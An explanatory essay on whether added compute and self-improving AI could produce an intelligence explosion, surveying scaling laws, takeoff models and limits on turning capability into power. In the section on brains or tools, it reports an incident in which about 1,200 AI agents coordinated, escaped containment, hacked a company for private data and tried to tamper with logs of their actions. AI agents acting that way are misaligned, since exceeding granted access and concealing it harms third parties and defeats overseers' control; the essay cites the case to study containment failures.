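# Does More Computation Yield More Power, and Could AI Self-Improvement Double in Weeks?

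## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which are in turn better at AI research, so that progress far outpaces what human researchers could manage alone. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The idea is more than sixty years old, and for most of that time nobody knew how to build the machines it described. AI systems now help write the code of their successors, and leading AI companies increasingly talk of giving them more of the design work, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

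In its most dramatic form, the argument ends with doublings that once took years taking weeks. Getting there requires five claims:

1. More computation makes an AI system more capable.
2. A more capable system has more power over the world, including the power to improve AI.
3. The improvements feed back, because the improved system does more or better research than its predecessor.
4. The feedback outruns the growing difficulty of further progress. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the gain from better researchers has to exceed the loss from harder problems.
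5. Each round of the loop is short.

The argument fails if any of its steps fails. Extra computation might stop increasing capability, and companies would then spend heavily on chips and gain little. Capability might not turn into power, so that a system could pass every examination but be unable to run a laboratory. The system might be good at everything except AI research, in which case it couldn't help build a better one. If discoveries got harder faster than the researchers got better, progress would speed up for a while and then fade. Even if none of this happens, the loop won't produce doublings in weeks if every round has to wait three years for a new factory.

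A loop can sustain itself and still run slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky adds that uranium is not evidence about AI.

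### The basic terms

*Compute* is computing power, measured in operations or in chips running for a given time. AI developers use *training compute* to create a model and *inference compute* to run it afterwards. More of either may improve the model's answers, just as a doctor may do better with more years of medical school or more time with each patient.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a given level of performance requires. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, just as the distance a car can travel is its fuel multiplied by its distance per litre. With ten times the fuel and twice the distance per litre, a car can go twenty times as far. The distinction between physical compute and algorithmic efficiency matters because software can improve overnight, while more chips have to be manufactured.

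*Capability* means what tasks a system can do, and how well. *Power* is the ability to bring about intended effects in the world, including against opposition. An engineer with no budget, no workshop and nobody's trust may have the capability to design an excellent bridge but lack the power to get it built.

The *doubling time* of a quantity is how long it takes to double. Savings at 7% interest double about every ten years for as long as the rate holds. Growth with equal doubling times is *exponential*. If the bank instead doubled the interest rate whenever the balance doubled, the second doubling would take about five years and the third about two and a half. Growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. It is *hyperbolic* when the doubling times shrink by a constant proportion, as they do here, so the balance would exceed any limit before a fixed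 date. Ord points out that doubling times can also shrink too slowly for that. A quantity that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on would double faster each time but would still be finite at every date.

A doubling time means little unless we know what quantity is doubling. The standard measure of chess strength, for example, is the Elo rating, defined so that a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while the computing capacity behind them grew exponentially. The post uses this as an argument against an intelligence explosion. But an Elo rating is a logarithm, as Ord explains, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed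 opponent. Both descriptions are correct, so the shape of a curve on one scale can't settle much by itself.

### Good and Solomonoff

The British statistician I. J. Good had the essential idea by 1959. In an IBM research lecture that year, which Pablo Stafforini excerpts on his website, Good proposed having a sufficiently capable machine design a better one, and said that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The classic statement of the argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first such machine would be the last invention that people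 need ever make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's use of "unquestionably" depends on a premise he doesn't state. A machine that designs a better machine has completed one round of improvement, but the second round may not yield as much as the first, and Good doesn't estimate how long a round would take. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, later stated the missing premise: a given increase in a system's intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

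Good guessed that going beyond human-level machine intelligence would not be very hard, but he offered no measurements. B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that doubling the cost of such a machine would, it was fairly probable, make it ultraintelligent. Good (1962) had made a bolder guess, that adding a small percentage to the cost of a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would produce a "baby Newton and better". He also thought, in a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

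Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, added arithmetic to the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years, that the speed of this improvement is proportional to the size of the computer science community, and that a fixed yearly budget keeps adding artificial members to that community. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the community is twice as large and the halving time drops from four years to two. Cheaper computing then buys more researchers per dollar, and they make computing cheaper still. In his equations, the size of the community reaches infinity at a definite date.

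How soon growth reaches infinity depends on the budget. If the yearly spending would be enough, at the starting price, to match the whole human community in one year, it takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. A budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the loop rather than the money.

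Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985, and that forty years of falling prices would cut the total price of ten thousand such machines to 100 million dollars. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about eleven years later. He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and that the assumption most likely to fail was continued exponential progress in hardware. He still thought a community at least a hundred times as productive was very likely.

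### The halving series

The best-known version of the argument is simpler and comes from "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, when he was about seventeen. It assumes that computer speeds double every two years because researchers find ways to double them. Suppose the researchers are programs, as able as humans, running on those computers. They take two years to double the speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage at length in *Singularity* (1998). Ord credits the series to Solomonoff, whose own numbers were different.

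| Doubling of computer speed | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | 3.88 years | 32 times |
| 6th | about 3 weeks | 3.94 years | 64 times |
| 7th | about 11 days | 3.97 years | 128 times |

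There are infinitely many doublings, but their total time never exceeds four years. If S is the total, everything after the first two years is the same series at half the size, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time. At the end of each doubling, the speed is 4/(4 − t) times its starting value, where t is the number of years elapsed. This formula describes a hyperbola and divides by zero at t = 4.

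The early steps of the series matter more than the infinity at its end. The sixth doubling takes less than a month, and it starts when computers are only 32 times as fast as at the beginning. Hardware has already improved by far more than that, so a short stretch of the series would be enough to produce doublings in weeks. An objection based only on ultimate physical limits doesn't rule that out.

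More importantly, the series rests on disputed assumptions. One is that every doubling requires exactly two years' worth of research, however many came before. If each doubling took 50% more work than the last, the total time would rise from four years to eight. If each took twice as much work as the last, the extra work would exactly offset the faster thinking, so every doubling would take two years and growth would be only exponential. If the work increased more steeply than that, each doubling would take longer than the last. The series also depends on new chips being available as soon as they are designed, and on researchers who think 32 times as fast never having to wait for an experiment.

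Eugene Leitl (1996), answering an early version of the argument on a futurist mailing list, denied its premise that computer power doubles every two years, and complained that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Hanson doubted that hardware had ever improved in proportion to the number of people working on it, and asked whether anyone had figures. In the same discussion, Damien Sullivan (1998) observed that engineers already used each generation of computers to design the next. Since this feedback loop had produced exponential growth, it was unclear why its next stage should be explosive.

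Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He still defended it as a lower bound because it left out any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson answered, more convincingly, that a scenario can't be a lower bound if it is pessimistic about one factor but very optimistic about several others.

The omission does, however, point to a real distinction between speed and intelligence. In the series, speed doubles, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes this kind of speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. A mind that runs a thousand times faster finishes its work sooner, but it may never have an idea that a better mind would have had.

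By 2013 Yudkowsky had dropped the hardware version of the argument. He no longer expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of what chips can do, to play much of a role, because new generations of chips take too long to build and an AI would do better to improve its algorithms and spread onto existing computers. This moved the argument to software, where much of the present debate takes place. He still had an open question about whether each round of improvement would yield less than the last, about the same, or more when a system reinvests its thinking in becoming a better thinker. He called these outcomes fizzle, combustion and explosion, and proposed that each side state the returns it expects precisely enough that historical evidence could refute them.

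### Bostrom's ratio

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, supplied much of the vocabulary the debate still uses. Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it the *takeoff*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The categories differ in how much people could do in response. Governments could pass laws and build institutions during a slow takeoff, but hardly anybody would have time to notice a fast one. Doublings that take three weeks would make for a moderate takeoff, since ten of them, a thousandfold increase, would take about seven months.

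Bostrom then writes the speed of the process as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort a given gain takes. Optimization power rises when a company hires researchers, and it gains a new source when the system begins to contribute to its own design. Recalcitrance rises as the easy discoveries run out, but it can also drop, for instance when someone removes a single obstacle that was holding back everything else. In the halving series, if progress is counted in doublings of speed, optimization power doubles every round while recalcitrance stays constant. Hanson in effect objects that recalcitrance rises too.

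The fraction is closer to a definition than to a theory. Neither the numerator nor the denominator has a natural unit, and one can fit almost any future into the fraction by choosing the two quantities to suit. Economists have since applied growth equations that replace them with quantities people can at least try to measure, such as chips, researchers and the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

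We can now ask more specific questions. How much capability does ten times the compute add, and how much of that capability is useful outside a test? When research effort doubles, does the efficiency of AI software more than double, or less than double? How much of each round of improvement is spent thinking, which faster machines can shorten, and how much is spent waiting for experiments, training runs and new chips? Has AI progress already begun to speed up now that AI systems do part of the research?

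## Does more computation reliably make AI more capable?

A company that gets ten times as many chips can train a better model, let its current model work longer on each question, or run ten times as many copies of it. The returns on these uses differ so much that "more compute makes AI more capable" is three separate claims.

The simplest way to use more compute is to run more copies of a model. If one set of chips can run a model that translates a thousand documents a day, ten sets can translate ten thousand. On work that divides into independent pieces, output grows almost in proportion to compute. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. The chips that trained the model could therefore run roughly a thousand copies of it. But some work has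 to happen in order. If a tenth of a project can't be divided, a hundred copies finish it about nine times as fast as one copy, and no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast.

How much a model gains from thinking longer depends on the problem. It can write out intermediate steps, try several approaches, or start again. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, sixty attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, reaching 95% takes three million attempts. Somebody still has to pick out the correct answer, which is easy when the answer is a computer program that comes with tests and hard when it is a business plan.

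Training changes the model itself, so every later answer and every copy benefits. Epoch AI combines training compute, T, and inference compute, I, in one formula. If doubling inference compute doubles output, and a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of x can keep output the same by using x^c times as much inference compute, then output is proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. In that case, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. But the exchange works only over a few orders of magnitude, and for any given task, more training probably stops being useful at some point. The formula also doesn't measure how good the model's best answer can get.

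### Scaling laws

The best-established findings about quality concern *pretraining loss*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be zero if the model always gave the right token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it always gave it a probability of one half. Researchers often quote *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

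As training compute C grows, loss falls roughly as

L = k × C^(−α)

where k and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. This is a scaling law, and the trouble is that α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell along such curves as they increased model size, training data or compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

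Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and used the same training compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a loss curve with a floor, since even a perfect predictor can't always know what somebody will write next. In their fit, the floor is 1.69 and Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94, so only about 0.25 was left to remove. Their constants imply that ten times the compute removes roughly 30% of the loss above the floor. That is a fairly good return on the part a better model could remove, though it looks poor as a share of the whole loss.

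Later results have shown curves of the same general shape, though the constants vary with the data and the design of the model. Developers deliberately train smaller models for longer than Hoffmann's recipe recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Pretraining has not plateaued. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, draws that conclusion from loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

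### Chess, weather and oil wells

An 11% lower loss means little to people who want a job done. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked at results people care about more directly. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from 10 times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
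|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error in 3-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of offshore exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

More computing power went with better performance in every field studied. The study's main conclusion, however, is that steady improvement takes exponentially growing computing power. In weather forecasting, each further reduction of a third of a degree in error takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. The average error of US three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, and the computing power behind American forecasts grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

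How poor these returns look depends partly on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the 242 points a chess program gains from ten times the computing power multiply its odds against a fixed opponent by about four. It would be expected to score about 80% against its former self. That gain is less than proportional to the added computing power, but it isn't negligible. Degrees Fahrenheit aren't logarithmic, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to the weather result.

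The figures for some of the five fields are less reliable than others. The researchers reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but found usable computing data for only five systems. In oil, they planned to compare four companies, but two had too few data points and Chevron's records looked unreliable, which left only BP. They also removed the time trend from BP's results because the easy wells were already gone, so computing power explains 85% of what remained, not of the original results.

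A more general problem with such data is that computing power and software improved over the same decades, so a regression on computing power alone can attribute to hardware gains that came from better programs. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields have run experiments showing that computing power causes the improvement. The US weather service, for example, can let a calculation run for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast gets better. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement over those decades it caused. In chess, the regression leaves only 12% of the variation for everything else, including better algorithms. Yet the same paper cites a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, years before IBM's far more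 powerful Deep Blue beat him.

### How much of the progress in language models comes from compute?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the contributions of compute and better algorithms. Using more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023, it estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute still contributed more to overall progress than better algorithms did.

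Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined the question again using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. They treated the remaining variation in scores as specific to the individual models.

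For the highest-scoring models, compute accounts for 80–90% of performance. The top models' training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while technical progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5, halving it roughly every seven months, which is close to the earlier estimate. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains just 32% of the variation in scores. Efficiency varies greatly between developers and also between models from the same developer, where a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

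Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. At that rate, a model that scores 50% would reach about 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and adds fewer points, partly because no score can exceed 100%.

The 80–90% figure has two limits when applied to today's models. The data stop in March 2025, before most reasoning models came out. Mertens and colleagues also calculate training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. This formula suits pretraining but leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. The figure therefore describes progress through larger pretraining runs, the main route at the time.

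A good deal of "algorithmic" progress also comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs raised it only 3.7-fold. Each experiment used at most 10^19 operations, which is tiny by industry standards, so the proportions may differ in a large training run. Still, the results suggest that more compute helps most when the training data has also improved.

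### Equal loss, unequal capability

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests, and o3 scored 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and developers reinforce whatever led to good answers.

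The comparison comes from Jared Kaplan, the physicist behind the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. A Japanese summary of the post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists figures for two more OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI score |
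|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model, had the lowest loss of the four and scored ten points more than GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning gave o3 a 22-point advantage with hardly any change in loss. GPT-4.5 is also the top model in the data that Mertens and colleagues used, so their frontier stops just before the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses. He infers that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

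Compute may still have contributed to these gains, because reinforcement learning uses compute, and so does the long chain of reasoning that o3 writes before it answers. The comparison shows that pretraining loss misses these gains, but we can't tell from it how much of the 22 points came from extra compute and how much from a better way of using it.

OpenAI's September 2024 figures for o1 give some idea of how much a model gains from using more computation on each problem. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. Making 1,000 attempts thus removed about three quarters of o1's errors, but took about 1,000 times as much computation as making one. Learning to reason raised the score far more, since GPT-4o, which lacked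 that training, solved 12%.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* exam 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to estimate how much improvement isn't reflected in loss. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, the ECI score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the improvement (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) came without better prediction. Ivanov doesn't know whether the same proportion holds for the leading closed models.

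The three common measures capture different things. Loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. It is precise and can't max out the way an exam score can. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss tracks the main source of modern AI's intelligence, because most other techniques only make use of what the predictor has learned. But loss figures from different companies usually aren't comparable, since they depend on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

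The ECI measures how well finished models do on tests. Epoch AI calculates it from 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It uses a statistical model to place them all on one scale, even when they took different tests. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. As with IQ, the size of a point depends on the method, so these scores don't mean that the newer model is 29% more capable, and it would be meaningless to speak of the ECI doubling.

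The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, expresses AI capability in human working time. A model has a one-hour horizon if it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. Because the measure has a natural zero and a natural unit, it makes sense to ask how fast it doubles. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time fell from about seven months to about 3.5 months in models from 2024 onward.

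The ECI's growth also sped up, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Both measures are more heavily weighted towards work with checkable answers, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

### How reliable is "reliably"?

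Developers can forecast average loss well enough to plan very expensive training runs around it. Particular abilities are harder to forecast, partly because a modest, smooth improvement in accuracy at each step can make the ability to do a long task seem to appear suddenly. If a task takes fifty steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time.

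Abilities also rise unevenly. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate scores for different subjects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. Extra compute doesn't improve every ability equally, and software engineering matters more than most subjects for having AI improve AI.

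For some problems, even a large increase in computing power brings only a small improvement. In a simplified game with ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining a million. A program with ten times the computing power can therefore look only one move further ahead, and one with a thousand times the power can look three moves further. Weather modeling has a milder version of this problem, because halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

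This kind of exponential growth in required compute applies to a particular method, and a better method can sometimes avoid it. A chess program can ignore hopeless moves or, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, spend its compute on judging positions instead of looking further ahead. So whether more compute solves a hard problem often depends on whether someone finds a better way to use it, which compute alone doesn't guarantee.

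### Does more compute make a mind better, or only faster?

Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence leads him to ask whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if nobody, inside or outside, experiences one. He considers a society of programs living in a virtual world whose computers keep getting faster. If everything in that world speeds up together, its inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks run faster along with their thoughts. People outside can follow events for a while by recording them and playing them back slowly, but they eventually fall too far behind. The virtual society may then come to look like random noise to them, as perfectly compressed data does.

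The answer depends on how the programs use their speed. If they use the extra time to compute more, they may get a better result instead of the same one sooner. Deep Blue's designers estimated that a tenfold increase in computing speed was worth about 200 Elo points, because a faster machine could look further ahead before its time ran out. If both players get machines ten times as fast, neither will win more often than before, but both will play better chess. A uniform speed-up may therefore look like no progress when minds are compared only with one another, but proofs and engineering problems don't get harder because everyone is thinking faster.

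Training is another reply to Hutter, because it uses compute to produce a different model instead of running the old one faster. His distinction still matters for a model that can't use extra time. GPT-4o on chips ten times as fast would give its usual answers in a tenth of the time, and OpenAI had to train a model differently to get o3's answers.

The halving series survives Hutter's doubt in any case, because it needs only faster researchers, not cleverer ones.

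## Does more capability give more power over the world?

Faster researchers don't affect the world until someone acts on their ideas outside the computer, for example by running an experiment, releasing a program, or persuading a government to build a reactor. The second step of the argument is that more capable systems will also be better at getting such things done.

Yudkowsky made the fullest early case for this. In 2013, nobody could measure how much a machine would gain by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, so he looked at evolution, the one process that had already produced a large increase in intelligence.

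### Evidence from human evolution

Many problems in computer science take exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that intelligence in general doesn't work this way. Brains grew only about fourfold in the five million years between Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, and Homo sapiens. The neural "algorithms" improved too, but that didn't take a hundred times as much hardware. The steps didn't take longer and longer either. By his rough dates, Australopithecus to Homo erectus took 3.2 million years, and Homo erectus to modern humans took 1.8 million. He concedes that other fossils would give other intervals, but he sees nothing like a tenfold slowdown.

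His second argument is about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and save the energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable over that period.

Natural selection achieved all this without foresight, by keeping random changes that helped. An AI that understood its own workings could search for improvements more cleverly, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

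One objection is that humans owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to their numbers and language. Many people accumulated the knowledge needed to build a Moon rocket over centuries, and a species can acquire the ability to do that only once. If most of the gain came from crossing this threshold, we shouldn't expect a somewhat better brain or AI to bring another gain of the same size. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely over the threshold, since they can talk but can't copy a skill from one head to another. He also doubts that such a young species has already passed every important threshold. That seems reasonable, though he admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute it.

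Evolution on Earth is also a single case. People can only study evolution on a planet where intelligence did evolve, so the record may make evolving intelligence look easier than it usually is. Larger brains may also have helped hominids partly because their main rivals were other hominids. If so, some of the benefit was a competitive advantage that disappeared once all hominids had larger brains.

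Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for most of the performance of the best language models up to early 2025. This counts against Yudkowsky's view that it is pointless to predict AI progress by adding up computing power. He reasoned that better algorithms explained most of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains.

### Copies, speed and coordination

In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against the rest of the world. More than fifty thousand people took part over the internet, about five thousand of them voting on a typical move, and Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign of how badly human minds add up. The World Team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but it couldn't copy one member's skill into the others. Nor could a hundred people pick up an analysis at the exact point one of them had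 reached. Software can do both. (Kasparov turned out to have been reading the team's discussions during the game, which, as Yudkowsky notes, weakens the example substantially.)

Copying could make an AI workforce very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The estimate counts human-equivalent work rather than running copies, so it isn't comparable with Epoch AI's figure of roughly a thousand copies per training cluster. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

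The benefit of faster thinking depends on the field. Particle accelerators run around the clock because their time is scarcer than the physicists', and astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little because they would still have to wait for telescopes. But most laboratories close overnight so that the researchers can sleep. Yudkowsky infers that scientists are the bottleneck in most fields, and that faster ones would speed up the work. This holds for the first doubling or two of thinking speed. After that, the equipment becomes the bottleneck in these laboratories too, and someone has to build better equipment.

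The value of having more researchers is harder to judge. Yudkowsky's impression is that science has advanced at a roughly constant rate even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. If bad institutions and slow communication explain this, AI systems could avoid these problems, but if discoveries have to come one after another, a million copies of an AI would be waiting for the same result. Yudkowsky leans towards the first explanation but acknowledges that the sociology of science isn't his field.

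### Brains or tools?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think comparing minds is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools, and AI is one of those tools. So the fair comparison for an AI system is a person who also has AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than that person.

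They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that power must increase with them, because people decide what a system may do. A company can give a program access only to the files it needs, have auditors check its work, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They also expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity and computers, because firms have to find uses for a technology and reorganise around it. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

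The argument that tools make people powerful explains why people today can do more than people ten thousand years ago, but not why humans, rather than chimpanzees, built the tools. Intelligence made the technology possible, even if developing it also took a long time and many people. If AI systems can invent new tools much faster, the argument offers little reassurance.

The comparison with a person using AI also fails wherever the person adds nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this for chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than accept the computer's move. They expect few real-world jobs to be like chess, because extreme speed seldom matters and many outcomes involve some error that nobody can remove. They also make two testable predictions, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading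 people to act against their own interests.

Restrictions on access don't always hold, however. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 internal agents on cybersecurity tests, each isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident counts against the idea that developers can simply decide how much power a capable system has, although better containment might have stopped it.

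### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. His example is an air force with plenty of pilots and no planes, which gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He suggests five things that might run short in the same way when intelligence is plentiful.

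| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | A possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time, and many have to follow one another | Experiments in a dish that replace those on live animals |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under one another's gravity | None in general |
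| Human constraints | Legal requirements for clinical trials, people's habits | Better trial systems, or science that makes trials cheaper or less necessary |
| Physical laws | The speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit | None |

Three of the five factors become less limiting over time. Amodei therefore expects them and the other factors to hold intelligence back at first, and intelligent systems to find more and more ways around them. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little.

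Amodei's best evidence for high returns is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but it took them another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit any gene. A lack of equipment doesn't explain the delay. Amodei estimates that biology makes about one discovery of this importance a year, that such discoveries drive more than half of its progress, and that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. These estimates are an insider's guesses. CRISPR is also an example chosen with hindsight, and there is no record of how many equally obvious-looking ideas failed.

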